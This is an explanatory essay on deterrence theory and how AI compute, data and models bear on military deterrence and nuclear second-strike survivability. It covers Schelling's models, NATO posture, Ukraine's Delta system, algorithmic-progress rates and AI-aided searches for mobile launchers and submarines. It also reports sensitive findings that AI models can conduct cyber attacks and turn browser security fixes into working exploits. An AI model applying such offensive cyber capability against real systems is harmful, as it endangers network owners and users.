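# Deterrence when algorithms and compute are strategic assets

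## How were nuclear and conventional deterrence meant to work?

Deterrence is the attempt to keep an adversary from doing something by convincing it that it would probably lose more than it gained. States have practised it for as long as they have had armies, but American economists, political scientists and military planners worked out most of the theory between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union then owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. Each side could estimate how many bombers and missiles the other had, and knew roughly what one warhead would do to a city. Military strength now also rests partly on the chips, data centres, data and artificial-intelligence (AI) models that armed forces use to find targets and plan operations. How much of the older theory still holds depends on the assumptions behind it.

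The American political scientist Glenn Snyder, quoted in Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, wrote that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. A minefield serves as defence when it destroys a tank column, and as deterrence when it persuades a general to leave the tanks in barracks. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described a theory of deterrence as a theory of the skilful non-use of military forces.

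### The attacker's sum

Suppose that a government is weighing an attack. Let *s* be the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* what the government would gain from success, *r* the chance that the defender retaliates, and *C* the cost of that retaliation to the attacker. The attack pays when

s × G > r × C

All four quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a defender who is stronger than the attacker believes gets no benefit from the extra strength until fighting starts. If G = 10, s = 0.6, C = 20 and r = 0.25, the expected gain is 6 and the expected cost is 5, so the attack is worthwhile. If the defender then fortifies the border and the attacker's estimate of its chance of success drops to 0.4, the expected gain falls to 4 and the attack is no longer worthwhile, even though the threat of retaliation has not changed. With s still at 0.6, the defender could instead have deterred the attack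 by raising r above 0.3 or C above 24.

Yamashita reproduces another version of the sum, by the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. Here p is the probability of retaliation, C the cost to the attacker, R the damage it risks and B the benefit. Because George uses a single probability, the attacker gets the benefit only if no retaliation comes. Real attackers can win the territory and still suffer retaliation, which is a reason to keep s and r separate, as the reference article *Deterrence theory* also does.

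Any such formula assumes a decision-maker who calculates. Schelling made that assumption because it was useful for developing theory, and he warned that the results might prove "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature". The formula also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by not acting, which is untrue in a crisis.

### Denial and punishment

Snyder's two routes to deterrence correspond to the two sides of the inequality. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, which lowers s. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, which raises r × C. During the Cold War, denial relied mostly on conventional forces and punishment mostly on nuclear ones, though Snyder conceded that no absolutely sharp line separates the two functions. Yamashita adds that recent non-nuclear weapons might also be used for punishment.

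Drawing on Snyder, Yamashita notes that a defender will very probably use its denial forces if attacked, and that the damage they would do is moderate and fairly easy to calculate from public information. Nuclear punishment would do enormous damage that is hard to estimate, but the defender is less likely to inflict it because the attacker may answer in kind. In the formula, a retaliation with C = 500 and r = 0.01 has the same expected cost of 5 as the one above. But if the attacker treats that 1% chance as zero, the whole deterrent disappears.

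John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) argued that when neither side expects nuclear use, the decision to attack depends on the kind of war the attacker expects to fight. A government that foresees a long war of attrition will usually hold back even if it thinks it would eventually win, whereas one that expects a quick armoured breakthrough is likely to attack. An attack with limited aims, in which an army seizes some territory and then digs in, falls between these cases. The argument fits the expected-gain calculation if G is the gain minus the attacker's losses from fighting. With s still at 0.6, attrition that cuts G from 10 to 8 lowers the expected gain from 6 to 4.8, just below the cost of 5. Comparing the number of tanks on each side is therefore a limited guide to whether deterrence will hold, because an attacker may expect very different wars against two armies of equal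 size.

### What makes a threat believable

NATO's Allied Command Transformation names capability, credibility and communication as the three elements of deterrence. Capability is the means to deny an adversary gains or to punish it. Credibility is how strongly the adversary believes that a state would carry out its threat. Theorists have focused mostly on credibility, because carrying out a nuclear threat could ruin the state that made it.

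Schelling argued that a state can gain power over an adversary by giving up some of its own freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so simply insisting on the lower price is unconvincing. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth, so the buyer really would refuse, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also noted that the seller may buy a release from the third party, so the commitment is only as firm as the bet is hard to undo.

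Stationing soldiers in a threatened place can make a promise to defend it more credible. American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack on the city would have killed Americans and made an American response more likely. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) treated their presence as a physical connection between the promise and its fulfilment. Such a force is usually called a trip wire.

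Communication between adversaries fails easily. Schelling imagined two bargainers who can bind themselves only by letter. Each mails an irrevocable demand before receiving the other's, and they end up committed to incompatible positions. Secrecy causes a similar failure. *Emerging disruptive technologies*, a paper on deterrence and new weapons by the British institute Council on Geostrategy, cites the film *Dr Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer any nuclear attack automatically but doesn't tell anyone. The institute's list of requirements for deterrence includes knowledge of the adversary's capabilities, an understanding on both sides of which acts would trigger a response, and enough time for governments to decide. A state with a new weapon has reasons both to reveal it, to deter, and to hide it, to surprise. Strategists often recommend signals that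 require a sacrifice from the sender, because a bluffer would be reluctant to make it.

A threat also needs a promise attached. Schelling pointed out that the prospect of massive destruction deters an enemy only if the enemy expects to escape destruction by complying. This is assurance, and it repairs the formula's assumption that waiting is free. Let *q* be the chance that the other side will attack anyway and *L* the loss if it does. Attack then beats waiting when

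s × G − r × C > −(q × L)

After the defender has fortified the border, attacking is worth 4 − 5 = −1, so a government that feels safe does not attack. If it believes there is a one-in-ten chance of being attacked even if it does not attack, with a loss of 20, waiting is worth −2 and attacking becomes the better option. Deterrence then fails even though the defender's capacity for denial and punishment has not changed. Schelling also warned that if a state threatens all-out retaliation for any transgression, an enemy that decides to transgress has every reason to begin with an all-out strike.

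### Surviving the first blow

A threat to retaliate deters only if the attacker cannot first destroy the means of retaliation. In the late 1950s some Americans held that the number of Soviet bombs did not matter so long as the United States could lay waste Soviet cities. The introduction to Air & Space Forces Magazine's reprint of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), an essay by Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, summarizes their argument. If 500 hydrogen bombs were enough to devastate the Soviet Union, it mattered little that the Soviets might strike with 5,000. Wohlstetter objected that a state must count the weapons that would still be usable after the enemy had attacked first. A state has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive an attack and then retaliate.

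Schelling gave an example in which the United States needs 100 surviving missiles to deter the Soviet Union, and each Soviet missile has an even chance of destroying one American missile. If the United States has 200 missiles, the Soviet Union must fire a little over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If the United States has 400, the Soviet Union must fire more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. The attacker needs about one missile per target in the first case, two in the second and three in the third, so when both sides have equal arsenals, larger ones are harder to disarm and harder to overtake by cheating on a treaty. Schelling called the model greatly simplified and too specialised to make a strong argument for arms races, but it did establish that disarmament does not automatically make a first strike less tempting.

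By this reasoning, counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's weapons, looks more dangerous than threatening its cities. The threat to cities gave each government a reason to behave well, because its own population would suffer if it did not. Schelling contrasted weapons fit mainly for striking first, such as exposed missiles that would not survive an attack, with weapons fit for striking back, such as missiles on hidden submarines. He thought that the United States should welcome Soviet submarines that it could not find, because a Soviet Union confident of retaliating would have less reason to fire early. The American navy still had to look for ways to detect them, in case the Soviets found a method first, but it ought to have hoped that the search would fail.

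Schelling wanted strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Stability can break down without anyone becoming more aggressive. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper, Schelling (1958) examined whether a small initial chance of surprise attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side feared what the other feared. In the formula, one side's worry makes it readier to shoot, which raises q for the other side, whose alarm then increases the first side's worry. Secure second-strike forces interrupt this process because a government that can absorb an attack and still retaliate can wait to find out whether a warning was false.

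### Promises to allies

A country's threat to retaliate for an attack on itself is fairly easy to believe, but a promise to defend an ally is less so. Using that promise to discourage attacks on the ally is called extended deterrence. NATO depended on such a promise from the United States because Soviet ground forces in Europe were much stronger than its own. Once Soviet weapons could reach American cities, Europeans had to ask whether a president would accept the destruction of those cities to defend theirs.

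The political scientist Robert Jervis, following Snyder, called the resulting difficulty the stability-instability paradox. If neither side dares to start an all-out nuclear war, each is freer to fight a smaller one. According to the Council on Geostrategy, the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart had already argued in 1954 that only a nuclear threat would ever lead a state to use nuclear weapons. If statesmen had been sure of that, great powers could have fought conventional wars without fear of nuclear escalation, but no such war came. The Council's explanation is that no government could be certain a conventional war would stay conventional, and that none had a truly vital interest at stake. This is plausible, though the absence of a war is weak evidence for any one cause.

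European governments feared that the United States would not use its strategic weapons to defend Europe, which Snyder called abandonment, or that it would use short-range nuclear weapons in a way that confined the war to European soil, which he called entrapment. The remedies conflicted. Stronger conventional forces improved denial, but Schelling observed that readiness for limited war can weaken the threat of massive retaliation by leaving a less drastic option. The Japanese analyst Shinichi Ogawa, whom Yamashita cites, saw counterforce as the best way to make the American nuclear umbrella credible, because a state that can limit the damage to itself has less to fear from escalation. That ability also gives an opponent reason to fear a first strike. Strategists in Washington therefore disagreed over whether to put mutual deterrence first, which somewhat weakened allies' confidence, or to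 prepare to fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed, which somewhat weakened strategic stability.

### From massive retaliation to a mix of forces

NATO's posture moved between these positions. According to Allied Command Transformation, the Alliance's early concepts relied on conventional denial, with American nuclear weapons in the background. By the early 1950s it had brought nuclear weapons openly into its plans, and its main deterrent became massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a conventional attack with a large nuclear strike. This threat had a large C, but r became doubtful once the Soviet Union could retaliate. Allies found it hard to believe that Washington would risk nuclear war over a seized border town, and Moscow could draw the same conclusion.

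During the 1960s the Alliance replaced it with flexible response, a range of conventional and nuclear options for answering an attack at a suitable level and threatening to escalate. American targeting policy also changed. In June 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, declared that the main aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's military forces, not its civilian population. Schelling read this as a way of continuing deterrence during the war, since surviving Soviet cities would still be worth bargaining over.

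The physicist Leo Szilard had suggested publishing a "price list" of the Soviet cities that the United States would destroy for each country the Soviets invaded. Szilard accepted that the Soviets would probably destroy an equivalent American city in return, and thought that willingness to bear the loss would prove American resolve. Schelling disagreed. Szilard's proposal was an extreme way to raise r, and flexible response was the Alliance's less drastic attempt to raise it.

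Lowther and Cimbala (2024) argue in *The Evolving Context for Deterrence* that NATO's deployment of American cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles in Europe in the mid-1980s led the Soviet Union to seek nuclear reductions. A treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles did follow, but the Soviet leadership had also changed by then, and they do not separate the effect of the deployment from that of the new leadership.

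Under its 2022 Strategic Concept, the Alliance combines nuclear, conventional and missile-defence forces with space and cyber capabilities. The Ankara Summit Declaration has since added commitments on AI. In the attacker's calculation, conventional forces and missile defences lower s, while nuclear forces supply most of C. Satellites and networks mostly support these forces by finding targets, guiding weapons and carrying orders, so Lowther and Cimbala expect a Russian attack to open with cyber operations meant to leave the Alliance blind and deaf.

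Lowther and Cimbala find gaps in each layer. European states have few air and missile defences. The aircraft that would carry the Alliance's nuclear bombs are vulnerable on their bases, and governments that decide collectively are unlikely to send them out before an attack arrives. Missile defence also brings an old complication, since Soviet leaders once feared that defences around American missile fields would let the United States strike first and then withstand the reply. Lowther and Cimbala want the Alliance to match Russia's range of weapons, including hypersonic missiles. More weapons can raise C, but their effect on stability depends on whether they would survive a first strike.

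As the stability-instability paradox would predict, the posture has also left room for hostile acts that fall short of war. NATO's *Deterrence and defence* page lists cyber attacks, sabotage of critical infrastructure, assassination attempts and disruption of civil aviation, and quotes Secretary General Mark Rutte as saying, "We are not at war, but we are not at peace either."

### The AI triad

AI capability has three inputs, which analysts call the AI triad: algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms are the methods developers use to build and train a model. Data is what the model learns from, and for military uses it includes sensor recordings and intelligence files that no company can buy. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run the model.

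Schelling's calculations about missiles depended on knowing how many weapons each side had. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a data centre, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, and the size of a data centre is only a rough guide to what its models can do. His argument that large arsenals are stabilizing also depended on slow change, since a rival would need years to build several missiles for every one it faced, whereas developers can change what a deployed model does with an overnight update.

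The theory also assumed that states owned the forces, so threatening a government meant threatening whoever controlled the weapons. But private companies train most of the leading models and own most of the data centres, and they sell to both civilian customers and governments. Finally, planners understood their weapons' effects well enough to estimate, for example, an even chance that one missile would destroy another. No comparable figure exists for a model that helps an air force choose targets or helps a cyber unit find a way into a network. The result varies with the data, the operators and the opponent's countermeasures, and the owner may not know it before using the model in a real operation.

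## Are compute, data and models enough to deter an attack?

Compute, data and models deter an attack only if they change the attacker's estimate of at least one of four things: the chance that the attack succeeds (s), the gain from success (G), the chance of retaliation (r) or the cost of that retaliation (C). A state needs compute to train and run models, and data to train them to recognise the enemy's vehicles or radio signals. But a state can own all three and still have only the same army as before to meet an attack.

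### From chips to something an attacker fears

The state has to turn chips into a trained model, and the model into military software that units use well. The units must then produce an effect on the battlefield that the adversary expects and fears. The investment can be wasted at any of these steps.

Buying chips does not guarantee a good model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training with large amounts of compute is a hard engineering problem that takes talented researchers. Good data is also necessary, and the research organisation Epoch AI suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data may explain most of the progress usually credited to better algorithms. Developers also cannot fully predict what a training run will produce. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish a model's performance,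 such as its error rate in predicting the next word, from its capabilities, such as writing working code. Capabilities can appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly. A ministry that can order a warhead of a given yield therefore cannot be sure in advance that a training run will produce a model able to find camouflaged guns.

The model then has to be built into software that takes in sensor data and gives soldiers something they can act on. GLOBSEC, a Central European think tank, pointed out in a 2023 brief that many older weapons lock custom software into particular hardware, which makes them hard to connect to anything new. Connections also fail in battle. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that victory requires dominance of the electromagnetic spectrum, the frequencies over which sensors, drones and headquarters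 communicate. If the enemy jams an artillery battery's radio link, the battery can't use a targeting model in a distant data centre.

Soldiers must also have the skill and the authority to use the software. If a battery commander needs an hour to get permission to fire, software that finds a target in ten seconds instead of ten minutes cuts the total from 70 minutes to about 60. Guns and shells also limit the gain. GLOBSEC expects even an old howitzer to become many times more efficient when software identifies its targets quickly. However, if a battery has enough shells for only 40 targets a day and the software already finds 60, a better model that finds 120 may help the crew choose more valuable targets but won't let them hit more than 40.

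A real improvement deters an attacker only as far as the attacker believes in it. In the earlier example, fortifying the border deterred the attack by cutting s from 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose that new software would cut s by the same amount, but the attacker believes in only a quarter of the reduction and puts s at 0.55. The attacker's expected gain is then 5.5 against an expected cost of 5, so the attack goes ahead.

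### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine completed most of these steps while at war. Its command-and-control system, Delta, connects sensors, weapons and units in one digital architecture, regardless of service or manufacturer. Ukrainian forces use it to direct artillery and drone strikes, run air defence, and treat and evacuate the wounded. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that commentators who credit particular drone models for Ukraine's battlefield progress in 2026 underestimate Delta's importance. No comparable system in any other European army covers all the services.

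EU countries, and often different services within one country, run separate command systems that exchange little information. A French radar may be unable to send raw data to an Israeli command system because the two manufacturers use different proprietary software. NATO has a common standard for sharing battlefield data, Link 16, but its designers had to work within the computing limits of the 1990s. Each radar or missile battery converts its echoes, called plots, into confirmed targets, called tracks, and shares only the tracks. If it can't identify an echo with confidence, it discards the echo as clutter.

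When several sensors observe the same thing, discarding weak evidence can make them miss a target they could have detected together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a drone is in a certain patch of sky, that a faint echo is five times as likely if the drone is there as if it is not, and that a radar reports a target only when the probability passes 90%. One faint echo raises the probability to about 36%, so three radars that each pick up one would all discard it. If one system receives the raw echoes and the radars' errors are independent, two echoes raise the probability to 74% and three raise it to 93%, which is enough to report the drone.

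Delta needs data centres to do this with drone footage, radar returns and intercepted signals. But Ukraine is not a leading owner of chips or developer of models, and the system worked mostly for other reasons. GLOBSEC describes forces that collected data from commercial satellites, weather forecasts and civilians' phones, and moved it over mobile networks and Starlink satellites to soldiers with easy-to-use software. The government had sought help from private companies before the full-scale invasion. The armed forces put people with programming skills into units, let them experiment, and gave lower levels of command more freedom. They also accepted risks that a peacetime army would not, such as running military software on ordinary phones that the enemy could hack or capture.

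ECFR gives no figures that separate Delta's contribution from that of the drones, guns and people connected to it. The case also tells us more about fighting than about deterrence. Russia invaded, which GLOBSEC calls a clear failure of deterrence, and kept attacking after Ukraine had shown what its software could do. But other governments have now seen such a system work, so a country that builds one should find it easier to persuade an adversary that the system matters. At their 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO allies promised to develop an interoperable warfighting cloud and AI models, but they have not yet settled who will control the software.

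### Compute compared with warheads

Nuclear warheads also depend on factories, delivery systems and trained crews, but compute differs from warheads in ways that affect almost every deterrence calculation.

| | Nuclear warheads | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Countability** | Governments can estimate a rival's arsenal from its missiles, bombers and submarines | Analysts can estimate the number of chips, but it is a poor guide to what the models can do |
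| **Visibility** | Satellites can photograph silos and air bases; submarines hide at sea | Satellites can photograph large data centres, but not the models inside |
| **Ownership** | States | Mostly private companies, which also sell to governments |
| **Speed of obsolescence** | Decades | A few years for chips, and often months for models |
| **Civilian use** | None | Most of it |
| **Certainty of effect** | Planners can estimate the damage from one warhead | The effect depends on data, software, soldiers and the enemy's response |

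Counting chips is a poor guide because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single numerical scale and fitted the relation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Ten times the compute with the same algorithms therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units. That is roughly the distance between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Since the frontier has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, a tenfold advantage in training compute is worth a little over eight months of progress at the frontier.

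In Schelling's missile example, by contrast, an attacker has ten missiles for every enemy missile, and each has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker could expect to destroy about 99.9% of the enemy's missiles. The comparison is rough, because Ho and his co-authors concede that no single number captures what a model can do and that benchmarks often lack realism. It still suggests that a government can't draw the same kind of conclusion from a rival's chip count that Schelling drew from a missile count.

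### Does AI transform deterrence?

*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* examines deterrence among people and between people and machines, and concludes that existing theories of deterrence do not apply. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a rival close to building a superintelligent AI could provoke a disarming preventive strike. They propose to manage this danger through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

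In a three-year project funded by Canada's defence ministry, the Carleton University political scientist Alex Wilner and two colleagues, Babb and Davis, studied how AI fits traditional deterrence theory. In the resulting Lawfare article, they argue that AI complicates tasks that theorists already knew were difficult, including communicating a threat clearly and preparing for the adversary to adapt. For example, an enemy that learns how a targeting model recognises tanks can change how its tanks look.

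Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, is more openly sceptical in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), and treats MAIM as an example of the hype around the subject. She borrows Michael Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity, arguing that AI enables military capabilities but is not one itself, and concludes that it will have no uniform effect on deterrence. Intelligence analysis, decision support, weapons and cyber operations each raise their own problems, though they share some features. Nobody knows how fast the technology will develop or how best to use it in war, and private companies with their own interests build most of it. The models are also opaque even to their makers, which makes it harder for an adversary to judge capability and intent.

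In Lonergan's account, even AI's military advantages can weaken deterrence. A weapon that acts on its own may make a threat more credible, but it weakens reassurance if the adversary doubts that anyone can call it back. Suppose that s = 0.4, G = 10 and C = 20 in the attacker's sum, and that automation raises r from 0.25 to 0.3. Attacking is now worth 4 − 6 = −2 instead of −1, so the threat is stronger. But if automation also leads the adversary to see a 15% chance of being attacked despite waiting, with a loss of 20, waiting is worth −3 and attacking becomes the better choice.

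She also doubts that a rival can be deterred from developing advanced AI, because no one can define the threshold that would trigger the threatened response. Deterring particular uses seems more feasible to her. Great powers have struggled to deter hostile cyber operations in general, but have had more success deterring specific attacks in specific contexts.

Lonergan offers these as propositions for others to test, and she limits them mainly to the technology of late 2025. Her comparison with electricity now fits cyber operations less well than other uses of AI, because a capable model can carry out much of an attack itself, without guns or shells. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that two models tested in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had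 seen. The institute's simulated networks have no active defenders, though, so the results don't show what the models could do against a well-guarded network. Elsewhere the evidence favours Lonergan. The older theories might well fail if machines decided when to retaliate, because they are about what people fear. When an army uses AI to aim its guns, AI changes how much an attacker expects to lose or gain, but the attacker still decides by weighing the two.

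### How an advantage wears away

Changes to those numbers do not last long, because better algorithms and data each year reduce the compute that developers need to train a model to a given level. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar figure from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Ho and his co-authors estimate sixfold, since b on their scale rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models and exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6.

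These estimates are very uncertain. The range in Ho's paper runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on which LLaMA family supplies k. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

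Suppose the leading state trains a model on 100,000 chips and its rival has 10,000. If the number of chips needed to train that model falls threefold a year, the rival would need about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two, so it could match the model after about 2.1 years. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, it could do so after about 1.3 years. A rival with one-tenth of the chips waits ln 10 ÷ ln g years, where g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. Gundlach's rate gives 4.9 years, and MIRI's gives less than seven months.

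The calculation assumes that the leader makes no progress, which no leader would choose. Pilz and his co-authors distinguish an access effect, in which better algorithms let more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which they let each developer, including the leader, do more with the same money. If both sides improve at the same rate and the leader keeps ten times as many chips, the rival remains about 0.39 units behind on Ho's scale. How much that gap matters depends on the task. A follower can catch up on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, which software already does correctly more than 99% of the time. In direct contests, such as finding a network's weaknesses before its defenders repair them, even a small lead may decide the outcome.

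The rival's stock of chips will also grow. If it doubles every year, the wait at the threefold rate falls from 2.1 years to 1.3. Even if the rival's spending stays flat, better hardware raises compute per dollar by about 30% a year, which shortens the wait to 1.7 years.

The leader's advantage could also last longer because it may keep its best methods secret, and a small developer may gain less from those that become public. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the measured algorithmic gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. These were the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most language models now use, and a better balance between model size and training data.

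A rival that can train a model as good as the leader's may still lack the chips to run it at scale. If the leader can analyse 10,000 drone video feeds at once, a rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the chips can analyse 1,000. The shortage eases over time, because the price of a given level of performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, but in a war that starts tomorrow the rival has only the chips it already owns.

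A rival can avoid the cost of training by using an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, roughly equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks may understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months could be nearly eight months.

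AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber operations by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On its test of 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Even a model that far behind can do damage. Epoch AI used the newer GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each.

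An advantage in models therefore lasts for months in some cases and a few years in others. Advantages in military data, connected weapons and trained units should be harder to copy, because nobody can download them, but GLOBSEC warned that Ukraine's lead was not guaranteed to last as China and Russia invested in similar software. It also criticised peacetime procurement that delivers products when they are nearly obsolete. If an army chooses the best model in the world and takes two years to approve and install it, the army will be two years behind the frontier on delivery, while an adversary that installs the best open-weight model within three months will be only about seven months behind.

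## Could AI make nuclear retaliation unreliable?

An AI advantage that lasts only a year or two could still be decisive if the leading state used it to disarm a nuclear rival. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace named three ways to remove a state's second-strike capability. The attacker could find and destroy the weapons, intercept the missiles that survive, or disable the command systems that transmit the order to fire. Partial successes would compound. If a missile has a 10% chance of surviving the attack, a 50% chance of receiving the order and a 50% chance of getting past the defences, its chance of reaching the target is 2.5%.

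### Accurate missiles and buried silos

More accurate missiles had weakened the simplest form of protection, the hardened silo, before AI entered the debate. During the Cold War, states put missiles in concrete silos that only a very close hit could destroy. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better guidance and sensors were ending that security. Their summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance that one warhead from an American submarine destroys a silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% by 2017. At the 2017 rate, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave 20 intact on average. Firing two at each would leave two, if the misses are independent.

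Press (2023) writes in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that until recently attackers could aim no more than two warheads at a silo, because the first explosion might destroy a warhead arriving behind it. Greater accuracy reduces that problem, and a third warhead would leave an average of 0.2 silos intact. Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads, because the destructive radius grows with the cube root of the yield. An attacker that halves its average miss needs only one-eighth of the yield and kills fewer civilians.

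A defender can still fire its silo missiles after its sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. This is called launch on warning, and it leaves leaders a few minutes to decide whether the warning is real. Weapons that the attacker cannot find give leaders more time, so retaliation now depends more on concealment.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which can leave their bases in a crisis and hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. To destroy them, an attacker would have to find them using satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals, then strike before they moved. AI is suited to finding them. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably collects more of this data than its analysts can study, and that China's military parades supply pictures for training a model.

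Whether an attacker can hit a mobile launcher after finding it depends on how far the launcher can move before the missile arrives. A launcher that can drive in any direction at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres an hour after a satellite last detected it. If satellites track it until the attacker fires, and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the area shrinks to about 1,260 square kilometres. A missile from a submarine close to the coast might arrive in ten minutes, reducing the area to about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain make the real areas smaller, but doubling the launcher's speed would make each area four times as large.

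Decoys complicate the search further. Suppose that 100 launchers are on the roads among 9,900 ordinary lorries, and that a model recognises 99% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the lorries for them. It will flag 99 launchers and 99 lorries, and miss one launcher. If the defender adds 1,000 decoys and half of them fool the model, the attacker will have 698 targets to hit.

There is little public evidence on how this contest would go. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles, though sensors have improved greatly since. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) used commercial satellite images to confirm an undeclared North Korean base that probably holds six to nine intercontinental missiles. However, CSIS did not credit AI with the discovery, and a base is much easier to find than a mobile launcher that has left it.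 According to The Korea Daily's *New North Korea ICBM base discovered, nuclear threat to U.S. mainland*, the launchers would move to dispersed sites in a conflict. A surprise attack while they are still parked at the base would therefore need far less tracking than an attack during a crisis.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals. Navies mostly have to listen for them, and a modern submarine makes little noise compared with ships, weather and marine life. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines have collided underwater because neither crew detected the other.

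To find submarines, an AI system would have to combine weak evidence from sonar, instruments that measure how a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar scans for faint surface wakes. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes adding satellites that measure depth with pulses of light. Some frequencies of light can reveal a submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Since satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, Pimpale thinks underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. Such drones now have limited endurance and can't easily report without revealing themselves, and the defender can sabotage them or distract them with recordings of submarine noise.

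Forecasts for missile submarines differ widely. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), from the Australian National University, judged that the submarines would likely lose their advantages within about 30 years. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, compares quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds a real but gradual improvement only where AI processes the sounds that passive sonar picks up. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, observes that the technologies that threaten submarines can also protect them and, according to Winter-Levy, expects submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to doubt American missile submarines.

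Cold War history gives the pessimists some support. Press says that in some periods the United States was trailing every Soviet submarine, often without Moscow knowing how exposed its fleet was. Winter-Levy says the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines unusually well, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but never well enough for a disarming strike. Either way, a government may lose part of its deterrent without knowing that it needs repair.

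### Ten submarines

Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one survives about 65% of the time. If the attacker raises its chance against each submarine to 99%, at least one still survives about 10% of the time. Winter-Levy estimates that a single submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.

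The submarines' chances of survival are probably not independent, because they share a design, a base and a set of procedures. Suppose instead that the tracking system has a 90% chance of finding all ten and a 10% chance of finding none. Each submarine still has a 90% chance of being destroyed, and on average one still survives, but the chance that any survives falls from 65% to 10%. The attacker is therefore less likely to face retaliation, but any retaliation could come from all ten submarines.

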